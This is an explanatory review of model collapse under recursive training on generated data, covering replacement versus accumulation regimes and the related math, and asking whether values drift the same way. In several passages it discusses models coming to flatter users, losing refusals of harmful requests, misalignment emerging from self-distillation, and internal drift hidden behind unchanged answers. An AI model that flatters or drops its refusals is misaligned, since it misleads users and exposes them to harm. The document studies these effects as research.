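# Model collapse in recursive training on generated data, and whether values drift the same way

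## How models come to train on the output of models, and what could change

Model collapse is the progressive loss of information about the original data distribution that can occur when developers train each new generative model on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Other researchers use "collapse" to mean a rise in average error, so readers need to know what a study measured to interpret a finding of collapse.

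Repeatedly training models on model output, the process behind collapse, may also change how they tend to behave. A disposition is a stable behavioral tendency, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering users. Value drift is an unintended change in a model's value-laden dispositions over several rounds of training.

### A distribution, its tail and one round of the loop

A generative model is a learned probability distribution over possible outputs. In the notation of Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, training starts from examples of an unknown distribution $p_{data}(x)$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until its own distribution $p_\theta(x)$ comes close. For a language model, $x$ is a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and

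$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

which means that the model assigns a probability to each next token given the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats.

Suppose a shop has 12,000 letters from customers, each with a clerk's reply. Nearly all concern deliveries and refunds. In twelve, the customer asks how to disable the safety cut-out on a heater, and the clerk declines to explain. Another is in Welsh. Those thirteen exchanges are in the tail of the distribution, its rare part.

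Now the shop trains a model on the 12,000 exchanges, has it generate 12,000 new ones, and trains a second model on the new set. Each round is a generation, and repeating it is recursive training. Even if the first model has learned every frequency exactly, an exchange that occurs once in 12,000, like the one in Welsh, has a chance of $(1-1/12{,}000)^{12{,}000}$, about 37%, of not appearing in the new set. If it doesn't appear and the second model also copies frequencies, that model gives Welsh a probability of zero, and no later model that learns only from its output can bring Welsh back. The refusals have only about six chances in a million of all vanishing in one round, though their number will go up or down by a few.

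Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of loss statistical approximation error and treat it as the primary source of collapse. They add two others: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution however much data it gets, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. Unlike the frequency-copier in the example, real networks generalise, so they can give some probability to a text that never occurred in training. This may restore a rare case, but it may equally produce errors that no person would have written.

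### Three routes into the training data

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, reviewed the published documentation of large language models and found that most are built in the same sequence. Developers pretrain a model on a very large corpus, fine-tune it towards particular behaviour, and later update it. Generated data can enter at any of these stages.

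Because developers pretrain models on web text, they can train one model on another's output without anyone intending it. For example, a hotel owner asks a chatbot for a description of the rooms and posts it, a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) copies the page, and a developer trains the next model on the crawled text. The description may well come from a competitor's model. Vu and colleagues criticize most work on collapse for ignoring that models on the open web train on each other's output as well as their own.

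Developers usually use generated text deliberately in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model to reproduce example replies to prompts. For example, a firm can have its existing model answer a thousand questions about tax instead of paying people to answer them. Researchers who must fine-tune models many times often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. Training changes only the thin matrices, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, it adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

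Self-distillation also trains a model on what it generates. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) defines it as a procedure in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra context, such as an instruction or a user's feedback, and training moves the student, which lacks that context, towards the teacher's token probabilities. The procedure becomes recursive when the updated student is the teacher in the next round.

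Later training often uses comparisons between replies. For example, a model writes one blunt reply and one encouraging reply to someone who wants an opinion of a weak business plan, and a second model picks the better one. If the second model keeps picking encouraging replies, training makes encouragement more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, using a fixed reference copy of the model as the baseline. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the new model to that reference.

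Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, use a form of DPO that needs no judge. After the seed round, they always treat the latest model's reply as chosen and the initial model's reply as rejected. Unlike an ordinary fine-tuning example, each comparison includes a reply to move away from as well as one to copy.

### What becomes of the old data and the old weights

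What happens to the Welsh letter depends on whether the shop keeps its archive. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares three data regimes. In its language-model experiment, each round of data had about 12,500 examples, close to the shop's 12,000. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. Under accumulation, the developer keeps the real data (produced by people or the world) and all earlier synthetic data (produced by a model), and adds the new synthetic data. Under fixed-budget accumulation, the pool grows the same way, but each generation trains on a constant-size sample of it.

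If every model generates 12,000 exchanges, the first three generations train on the following:

| Regime | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Clerk-written refusals in generation 3's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 12,000 real | 12,000 from model 1 | 12,000 from model 2 | 0 |
| Accumulation | 12,000 real | 12,000 real, 12,000 synthetic | 12,000 real, 24,000 synthetic | 12 |
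| Fixed-budget accumulation | 12,000 real | about 6,000 real, 6,000 synthetic | about 4,000 real, 8,000 synthetic | about 4 |

The zero means that the third model learns about refusing only from the second model's output, so it may still refuse if that output includes refusals. In the two accumulating regimes, the share of real data falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on. With plain accumulation, the Welsh letter still stays in the training set permanently, but under the fixed budget it has a one-in-three chance of being in the third model's sample.

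Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, contrasted replacement with accumulation because earlier work had largely assumed replacement. That assumption is hard to defend for pretraining. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Vu and colleagues think fixed-budget accumulation is closest to practice, since developers of the Llama, GPT and Phi families reuse old sources and add new ones. The argument is weaker for fine-tuning, where a developer can easily train only on the last model's answers, as Roe and colleagues do in their supervised experiments.

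The shop must also choose which weights to start from. With a fresh start, it trains its third model from the same original weights as the first, so the second model affects the third only through generated text. With continued training, the third model starts from the second model's weights, including any changes from the last round, whether or not they show in the letters. Either option can go with any of the three data regimes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues train a newly initialised language model each time, while Roe and colleagues try both options in their preference experiments.

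Researchers disagree about whether developers train each new model from the previous version's weights. Vu and colleagues say that updates generally start this way, while Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model made by retraining its predecessor. Schaeffer and colleagues' account looks safer for pretraining, because the evidence that Vu and colleagues tabulate is about shared data sources and leaves open whether weights are inherited. After pretraining, however, providers often update a deployed model on fresh preference data, as Roe and colleagues note, and continuing to train the same model is a natural way to do this.

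### Accuracy, variety, averages and dispositions

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Much of the confusion comes from treating several quantities as one, and the shop's letters can illustrate the differences. Accuracy falls if the replies start giving the wrong deadline for refunds. Variety falls if every reply opens with the same sentence. The average of some attribute moves if the replies become a little warmer each round, which can happen without any loss of variety. A disposition shown only in rare situations changes if the model starts explaining how to disable the cut-out.

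That last change is easy to miss. Letters about the cut-out make up 0.1% of the total, so if the model went from always refusing to never refusing, the error rate over all letters would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\ell(f_t(x))]$, which is the expected loss $\ell$ of the $t$-th model $f_t$ over all real data, from tail risk, which is the same expectation over rare data alone.

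In practice, these quantities do not always change together. When one repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, discarding the earlier data each time, the spread shrinks towards zero while the mean drifts further and further from where it began. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the drifting mean, not the loss of the tails, makes the total error grow without limit. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on a growing collection of face pictures, the generated faces still differed along major lines such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear, and the test error rose only slowly. Neither case involves values, but both are good reasons not to infer one kind of change from another.

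### How to measure a disposition

Asking a model about its own dispositions is a poor test, because the parameters that produce the answer are the ones that may have changed. Researchers therefore have another model judge its replies to set questions. Roe and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each reply from 1 to 100 for how strongly it shows a given trait. They call it "amplification" when the score rises over the generations, "maintenance" when it stays level, and "decay" when it falls. A rise counts as amplification only if the score is at least 15 points above that of the seed model (the one they first trained to have the trait) at some point from the fourth cycle on. This margin is meant to exceed the noise in the judge's scores.

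Harmful requests are rare. The shop had only twelve relevant letters, so it could hardly distinguish a refusal rate of 90% from one of 100%. Refusal benchmarks avoid this problem by including only harmful requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two of them. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe questions, and a judge model classifies each reply as refusal or compliance. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, and the judge scores the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1.

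Researchers with access to a model's internals can also read its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. They look for directions in the activations that separate replies with a trait from replies without it, and measure how far training moves the model along them. These readings can change even when the answers don't. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful examples. The internal readings moved steadily with that share. The answers stayed indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the examples were harmful, and changed only at 90%. With the reasoning switched off, the answers shifted steadily too. This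 is a single-author preprint on two small models, with drift that Kaplan induced on purpose, but it shows that unchanged answers under one setting do not establish an unchanged disposition.

A change in wording need not mean a change in values. If the shop's model used to decline the heater request in a dozen different ways and now always uses the same sentence, it has lost variety but still refuses as often as before. Judges can mistake one kind of change for the other. In one run by Roe and colleagues, a model with a trait of superstitious optimism reached roughly the maximum score with replies made up mostly of lucky emojis, and it is unclear in what sense its optimism had grown. Chance also produces differences, so Kaplan first compares two samples from one unchanged model, where the true difference is zero.

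### The two questions

Shumailov and colleagues raised the question of whether recursive training ruins the output distribution when they asked what happens to successive versions of GPT once language models write much of the text online. The question needs a separate answer for each data regime, kind of loss and number of generations. A theorem about infinitely many generations, with no real data after the first, may be true and still be little help in predicting the fifth version of a model whose developer has kept the original real data.

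Recursive training may also change a model's values. Sampling error alone causes neutral drift, which has no preferred direction, so the shop's twelve refusals may become nine or sixteen. A steady push in one direction needs another cause. One candidate is selection, where people, a reward model or another model choose which generated examples to train on. Another is the learner's bias, meaning what a learner tends to infer before it sees any data. Evidence of collapse can't establish whether values have drifted, since a model might lose half its vocabulary and refuse exactly as often, or write as well as ever and refuse less. Evidence that a trait can pass from one model to the next isn't enough either. Xie and Hu discuss subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from generated data unrelated to that trait. They distinguish it from collapse because it involves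 a single step of training and doesn't necessarily reduce quality. They leave the question of whether such traits persist over many steps for further work.

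## Theory: what happens when each model learns only from the last

Most of the theorems about collapse assume replacement, meaning that each model trains only on data generated by the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues describe a more general loop, in which each new dataset can mix a share $\alpha_i$ from the newest model's output, $\beta_i$ from the previous round's data and $\gamma_i$ from the original data. Their proofs cover only replacement, with $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ set to zero. The article first appeared with $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$ set to zero, which would have meant no newly generated data at all. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes this error.

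The three sources of error build up differently. Sampling error occurs in every round because every dataset is finite. Limited expressiveness may add error only once. For example, a single bell curve will fit data with two humps poorly, however much data there is. But the next model only has to fit a bell curve to the output of another bell curve, which it could do perfectly with enough samples. Imperfect training can add error in any round, even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent anything.

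These errors can also make one another worse. An overfitted model may give high probability to text unlike anything in its training data. It then generates such text, and the next model learns it as if people had written it. According to Shumailov and colleagues, a more flexible model may therefore either counteract sampling noise or compound it.

Sampling error is enough to cause collapse by itself, so many of the proofs assume a model that copies frequencies perfectly.

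### A disposition that appears in 1% of replies

Suppose a model flatters the user in 1% of its replies. A developer draws $n$ replies from it and trains the next model, which flatters exactly as often as the replies in its training data do. If the old frequency is $p$, the new one is

$$p'=\frac{X}{n},\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(n,p).$$

If a model flatters in 1% of its replies and the next model learns only from 100 of them, there is a $0.99^{100}$ chance, about 37%, that none of the 100 contains flattery. The next model then never flatters, and neither does any model after it. With 1,000 replies, the chance is about 0.004%.

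A larger sample postpones the end of this process but doesn't prevent it. The frequency moves up and down at random until it hits 0 or 1, and it can't leave either value, since a model that always flatters or never flatters gives its successor nothing else to learn from. A convenient measure of the remaining variety is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when half the replies flatter and zero when all or none do. The new frequency has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$, so

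$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')]=p-\left(p^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)=\left(1-\frac1n\right)p(1-p).$$

With 100 replies a round, expected variety falls by 1% each time and halves in about 69 rounds.

The expected frequency of flattery stays at 1% throughout. If a thousand developers ran the same loop, the average frequency across their models would remain near 1%. But each developer eventually has a model that either always flatters or never does, so the average can stay near 1% only if about ten of the thousand models always flatter. Flattery therefore takes over with probability 1% and disappears with probability 99%. The estimate is right on average across all the developers, even though each developer's own model collapses.

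Population geneticists know this process as the Wright-Fisher model, which they use for gene variants in a population of fixed size where no variant has an advantage. Neutral drift eventually leaves only one variant. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the parallel with language models, with words in place of gene variants.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for a simple language model that stores a separate list of next-token probabilities for each context, or sequence of preceding tokens. Total collapse is the paper's term for the probabilities in a context converging on a single token. If each model learns only from the last, total collapse is certain, and the chance that a given token is the one left equals its original probability in that context. The early and late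 stages of collapse are therefore parts of one process, in which rare tokens tend to disappear first, then common ones, until only one remains.

Their measure of variety shrinks by the same factor as above. If $S_m$ is the expected sum of the squared token probabilities in generation $m$, then

$$1-S_m=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^m(1-S_0).$$

They also bound the average time to total collapse. For two equally likely tokens and 100 samples per round, it lies between 100 and about 4,950 rounds. Their simulations suggest that the time grows roughly in proportion to $n$, the number of samples per round, while the upper bound grows roughly as $n^2$.

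### How long forgetting takes

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate how long a rare word lasts. If it occurs $\lambda$ times in the original data, the probability that it is still there after $k$ rounds is at least

$$1-e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k},$$

and $g_k$ always lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$. The time it takes to forget a word is therefore roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. The same formula applies to flattery. If 1% of the original replies flatter, the figures are as follows (those for ten rounds come from the bound, which is close to the true value for rare items):

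| Replies per round | Chance that flattery is absent from the next dataset | Chance that it is still present after ten rounds | Rounds until expected variety halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | about 16% | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 82% | 693 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | over 99.99% | 6,931 |

Suresh and colleagues tested their bounds on models that predict the next word from counts of short word sequences in Wikipedia text, with a million generated tokens per round. The bounds fitted well even for longer sequences, which the proof doesn't cover.

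Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time, at least if training is close to statistically optimal. Seddik and colleagues expect total collapse in a given context to come fairly quickly. The groups disagree mostly about what $n$ counts, and their formulas are compatible. Suresh and colleagues count the whole dataset, which is very large in practice, while Seddik and colleagues count only the examples that share a context, which may be few.

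For dispositions, the relevant sample size may well be the number of examples that involve the disposition. The shop described earlier has 12,000 letters, but only twelve ask how to disable the heater's cut-out. If the clerks declined ten times and explained twice, and every generated set also contains twelve such letters, the expected variety of the replies halves in about eight rounds, and there is a one-in-six chance that the shop ends up with a model that always explains. If the clerks declined all twelve times, the replies have no variety to lose, so a model that copies frequencies won't start explaining as long as such letters keep turning up.

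A real network may do better or worse than this, depending on how it generalises. If it learns to decline from thousands of letters about other dangerous products, it effectively has a much larger sample than twelve, which a list of separate contexts can't represent. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with the Wright-Fisher model and finds a measurable bias on top of the drift. The two sequence-generating networks assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly than drift predicts but also preserved spurious items. The rates in the table are therefore a baseline for sampling error, not forecasts for a particular language model.

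### Why a bell curve narrows while its centre wanders

Many attributes come in degrees, such as how warm a reply is. The standard model for these is a bell curve. In each round, a developer fits a mean and a variance to $n$ samples and then draws $n$ new samples from the fitted curve. Suresh and colleagues write this as

$$\mu_{k+1}\sim N\!\left(\mu_k,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n}\right),\qquad \sigma_{k+1}^2\sim\sigma_k^2\,\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1},$$

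where $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is the sum of the squares of $n-1$ independent standard normal variables.

Every round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, yet the variance tends to shrink. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves $1.1\times0.9=99\%$ of the original. More generally, the logarithm of a varying factor with average 1 has a negative average, which here is about $-1/(n-1)$. Each round adds one such term to the logarithm of the variance, so over many rounds the logarithm heads towards minus infinity and the variance towards zero. With 100 samples a round, a typical run loses half its variance in about 69 rounds, much as in the two-outcome case.

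Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, ran a version of this loop 10,000 times with a known mean, a true variance of 1 and 100 samples per round. The estimated variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of the runs after 100 rounds and in over 70% after 500, but the largest estimate after 500 rounds exceeded 10,000. A few runs with an enormous variance keep the average from falling while nearly all the others collapse.

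For this reason, Xu and colleagues object to defining collapse by the expected error. The expected squared error of the variance grows without limit, which suggests estimates that are far too large, but the estimate usually ends up near zero. They instead define collapse by the probability that the estimate ends up more than some fixed distance from the true value. This definition seems better for a developer, who will normally run the loop once.

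The same distinction clears up what happens to the centre. In each round it takes a random step with a standard deviation of $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. Because the expected variance stays at $\sigma_0^2$, the expected squared distance from the starting point after $k$ rounds is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu_k-\mu_0)^2]=\frac{k\,\sigma_0^2}{n},$$

which has no upper limit. Shumailov and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the distance between the whole fitted curve and the original distribution. In a single run, however, the steps get smaller as the curve narrows, and Suresh and colleagues prove that the centre settles at some finite value. They plotted 25 runs with 100 samples a round, and the spread went to zero in all of them while the centres ended up in different places. If the curve described warmth, each developer would finish with a model whose replies were all equally warm, at a level set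 largely by chance.

Not every problem has runs that settle down like this. For linear regression under replacement, *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the expected test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It also proves that the error diverges with probability 1, so the error doesn't level off in most runs while the average grows.

### How many samples would prevent collapse

Since sampling error is what drives these results, one remedy is to generate more data each round. Xu and colleagues work out how much more. In their simplest case, the developer knows the spread of the bell curve and re-estimates only the centre. The initial dataset has $n$ real samples, and the generated dataset in round $t$ has $c_t n$. After $T$ estimates, the variance of the latest one is

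$$\frac1n\left(1+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac1{c_t}\right).$$

With datasets of constant size, this grows by $1/n$ every round. If the dataset doubles each round, it never exceeds $2/n$. Increasing the dataset size in proportion to the round number $t$ is not quite enough, because $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ has no limit, but any higher power of $t$ is enough. Xu and colleagues prove that such growth also suffices for a broad class of other unbiased estimators. In simulations that began with 100 samples, growth at the rate $t^{1.1}$ kept the average error steady for 2,000 rounds. By the end, this schedule requires more than 400,000 samples per round.

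Systematic error is harder to offset with a growing dataset than random error. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the centre of a distribution from 200 samples. One averages 100 of them and ignores the rest, while the other averages all 200 and then adds $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07. Both have the same expected squared error in any single round. Over 100 rounds, however, the random errors of the unbiased method partly cancel and leave a typical error of about 1, whereas the additions in the biased method sum to about 7. When the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as it does here, the sample size $n$ has to grow faster than $t^2$ over rounds $t$ to prevent collapse. If the bias doesn't shrink with $n$ at all, no growth rate is enough. A training method that made replies slightly more flattering each round could therefore matter more in the long run than sampling noise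 of the same size in one round.

The loop can also bring an estimate closer to the truth by luck. Xu and colleagues show that in the Gaussian case, the chance that a model trained on generated data beats the model trained on real data is always below one half, however large the generated datasets are. With a single number to estimate and datasets of equal size, the chance is about 35% after the first round of generated data. Without outside information, more rounds are more likely to worsen the estimate than improve it.

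### Rare cases and the value of more data

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers add data. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to these laws when the data come from another model.

Their simplest learner is a lookup table in which every question a customer might ask has one right answer. The model gives that answer if the question appeared at least once in training. The $i$-th most common question has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, so there are always rarer questions left to learn. With $T$ real examples, the error is roughly proportional to $T^{-c}$, where $c=1-1/\beta$. For $\beta=3/2$, the developer needs eight times as much data to halve the error.

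Now suppose that the $T$ examples come from a model that had itself trained on $T_0$ real ones. That model has seen only about the $k\approx T_0^{1/\beta}$ most common questions, and its output contains no others. The error becomes

$$E\approx T^{-c}+T_0^{-c}.$$

If $T_0$ is a million and $\beta$ is again $3/2$, the tail ends at about the 10,000th question, and the added term is about 0.01, ignoring constants. No amount of generated data gets the error below that level. After $m$ rounds of replacement the added term is $m\,T_0^{-c}$, so ten rounds raise the minimum error to about 0.1.

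A short chain may not do much harm, however. If the earlier models each trained on far more data than the last one, the error they add is small compared with the error the last model would have made anyway. Dohmatob and colleagues give a chain of 25 generations as an example that could avoid collapse this way.

Developers also cut the tail on purpose when they generate text. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely ones. If flattery were a single yes-or-no choice with a probability of 1%, a temperature of 0.9 would lower that probability to about 0.6%. Unlike sampling error, which is neutral, these settings favour whatever is already common. When they thin the tail without removing it, more data still reduce the error, but more slowly.

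To test the theory on a language model, Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama2-7B on about 2.2 million passages of 128 tokens. The model then used the first 96 tokens of each passage to generate a new version of the last 32, and the next model trained on the result. The first generated dataset was less useful for training than the original, and the second was much less useful than the first. This agrees with the predicted loss of scaling. But they used top-p sampling and a temperature of 0.9 in every generation, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from finite samples and how much from those settings.

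They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such a network learns new divisors in bursts, each resembling the arrival of a new skill. When it trained only on generated examples, it did not learn some of the skills that it learned from clean data.

In the lookup model, mixing in any fixed share of real data eventually ends the plateau, but the dataset may have to be huge. With the tail cut at question 10,000 and 2% real data, the error starts to fall again only at around 50 million examples. Adding real examples of rare questions can also fill the gap, but only if they start right where the generated ones stop. If they start much further out, the questions in between are still missing and the plateau remains.

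### Drift without a preferred direction

These theorems about replacement leave out outside signals such as new real data, user complaints, and the selection of better replies. Seddik and colleagues treat the purely synthetic setting as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. There are also proofs that the error stays bounded when data accumulate.

Within those limits, the theory applies to all values in the same way. Flattery or refusal that starts at 1% will probably vanish, because the outcome depends only on how common the behaviour was at the start.

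Repeated runs can therefore help separate drift from a push, but how much they help depends on how common the disposition is at the start. If it appears in half of all replies, drift is equally likely to spread it to every reply or remove it, so ten independent runs would all end the same way only about 0.2% of the time. If it starts at 1%, drift has a 90% chance of removing it in all ten runs, so its disappearance would be poor evidence of a push against it. Its spread to every reply in two or more of the ten runs would be much stronger evidence of a push in its favor, since drift would produce that only about 0.4% of the time.

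Researchers seldom continue a loop until a disposition has vanished or become universal, but the same reasoning works for a few rounds. Suppose a model flatters in half of its replies, and each generation trains on 1,000 replies from the last. After five rounds, sampling error alone would give the rate of flattery a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If the model then flattered in 80% of its replies, the change would exceed eight standard deviations, and sampling error could hardly explain it.

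## Theory: what keeping real data changes

When each round's generated data replaces the earlier data, sampling error builds up from one model to the next. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that in linear regression, a developer can limit the total error by keeping the old data, no matter how many rounds follow.

### Where the factor of π²/6 comes from

Suppose the shop predicts how many days a delivery will take from $d$ features of the order, such as its weight and the distance. The true relationship is $y=x\cdot w^*+\varepsilon$, where $w^*$ holds the correct weight for each feature and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The shop fits the weights to $T$ past orders by least squares and gets $\hat w_1=w^*+e_1$, where the error $e_1$ comes from the noise in those orders. The test error is the expected squared error on new orders, beyond the unavoidable $\sigma^2$. For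 independent features on a common scale, it equals

$$E_1=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

With ten features and 1,011 orders, that is 1% of $\sigma^2$.

The shop now has the model generate delivery times for the same orders, again with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A fit to the generated times alone gives $\hat w_1+e_2$, where $e_2$ is a new error of the same expected size as $e_1$. Under replacement, this fit is the second model, and the $n$-th model is off by $e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n$. These errors are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add, and the test error is $nE_1$.

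Under accumulation, the shop fits its $n$-th model to the real block of data and all $n-1$ generated blocks. Every block contains the same orders, so the joint fit is the average of the separate fits. The first $n-1$ blocks average to $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the newest block alone gives $\hat w_{n-1}+e_n$. Therefore

$$\hat w_n=\frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1}+(\hat w_{n-1}+e_n)}{n}=\hat w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}.$$

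The newest block makes up one $n$-th of the data, so its error moves the estimate only one $n$-th as far. Squaring turns $1/n$ into $1/n^2$, and the test error is

$$E_n=E_1\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1\approx1.645\,E_1.$$

Accumulation also gives later models more data, but extra data alone does not keep the error bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out a third case, in which the $n$-th model trains on $nT$ examples that all come from its predecessor. The error then grows as $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$, which has no limit. The table gives the test error in each case as a multiple of $E_1$.

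| Models trained so far | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.645 |

However, accumulation leaves the original error $e_1$ in the estimate at full size, because each generated block is centred on the current estimate and never pulls it back towards $w^*$. The shop would get a better estimate by ignoring the generated times and using only its 1,011 real ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) compares this to bootstrapping, in which a statistician resamples one dataset many times. Bootstrapping helps to estimate uncertainty, but it can't add information that the dataset lacks.

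### Which models the bound covers

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the factor to exponential families, a large class of statistical models that includes bell curves, coin flips and counts. Their result applies to averages, medians, logistic regression and many other methods that minimise a loss summed over the data. With enough data, the error of these estimates is approximately an average of small contributions from each example. The newest batch therefore has a weight of $1/n$ again, which leads to the same sum of $1/n^2$.

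If a developer starts with 10,000 real examples and adds generated data to them at each step, every later model is at least as accurate as one trained on about 6,100 real examples alone. If each new dataset replaces the previous one, the tenth model is only as accurate as one trained on 1,000 real examples.

The proof requires large samples in every round, real data that follow the assumed family, and inputs whose distribution the models don't have to learn. The last layer of a language model is a form of logistic regression, so the theorem could apply when a developer retrains only that layer, but it doesn't apply when the network relearns its internal features in each generation.

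Dey and Donoho also did not prove a bound for fixed-budget accumulation, which Schaeffer and colleagues call perhaps more realistic than plain accumulation. They simulated it for 100 rounds and found that the error seemed to level off above 1.645, but they couldn't tell whether it was still rising slowly. In the simple case of estimating an average, one can calculate the error. Each model's sampling error affects that model in full and later models in diluted form, through the data it adds to the pool. The total is about 2.65 times the original error for the tenth model and approaches 2.93 times, so the fixed budget adds substantial error, but the total stays bounded.

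### A small share of flawed data

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that generated data can eventually stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, even if only 1% of the dataset is generated.

They consider a single round of training on $n$ examples, of which a share $p$ follows a slightly wrong rule, $w^*+\delta$. The quantity $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the predictions of the wrong rule and the right one. Least squares settles on a compromise close to $w^*+p\,\delta$, so when $n$ is much larger than $d$,

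$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2.$$

Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1 and there are ten features, a 10% share of flawed data leaves a minimum error of 0.01, which equals the first term at 1,000 examples. A 1% share leaves a minimum of 0.0001, and the first term doesn't get that low until 100,000 examples, or ten billion if there are a million features. So the theorem applies to a 1% share, but a developer might never have enough data to notice the minimum error.

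Giving the generated examples less weight doesn't help much. Dohmatob and colleagues show that any fixed positive weight still leaves a minimum error, and that the best weight tends to zero as the dataset grows. They also examine repeated mixing, in which the developer trains on the mixture, uses the new model to regenerate the synthetic part, and mixes again. If $p$ is the share of generated data, each round multiplies the original flaw's contribution to the squared error by $p^2$, so when $p$ is one half, five rounds cut it to about a thousandth. In simulations, repeated mixing restored the rate at which error falls with more data, but the models still did worse than models trained on the real half alone.

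Poor synthetic data may harm larger models more. In a simplified model of neural networks, Dohmatob and colleagues found that size generally increased the damage, although the trend could reverse once the network had more adjustable parameters than training examples.

### Why both results hold

The minimum error depends on $c^2$, which varies when models train on each other's output. *Strong Model Collapse* calculates it in an appendix for a chain in which each generation trains on $T$ examples from the previous one. The result is roughly the number of generations times $\sigma^2d/(T-d)$, so $c^2$ shrinks as $T$ grows. The generated data in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof have only this kind of flaw. If the shop had begun with ten times as many real orders, the error would be about a tenth as large in every round.

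A fixed $c^2$ describes a fault that larger samples don't correct. For example, a model might always underestimate deliveries to islands because it can't represent ferry timetables.

The two groups also use different baselines. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare the tenth model, whose error is $1.55E_1$, with the first, which trained on $T$ real examples. But the tenth model trains on $10T$ examples, and if all of them were real, its error would be about $0.1E_1$. Its actual error is about 15 times that, and the ratio grows with each generation. The factor of 1.55 matters to a developer who has run out of real data and worries about contamination, while the factor of 15 matters to one who is deciding whether to collect more real data or generate synthetic data.

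Finally, Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error grows without limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues say that it collapses if more data no longer help. Under accumulation with one batch of real data, the error stays bounded but more data don't help, so the model collapses only by Dohmatob and colleagues' definition.

### The case against the catastrophic forecasts

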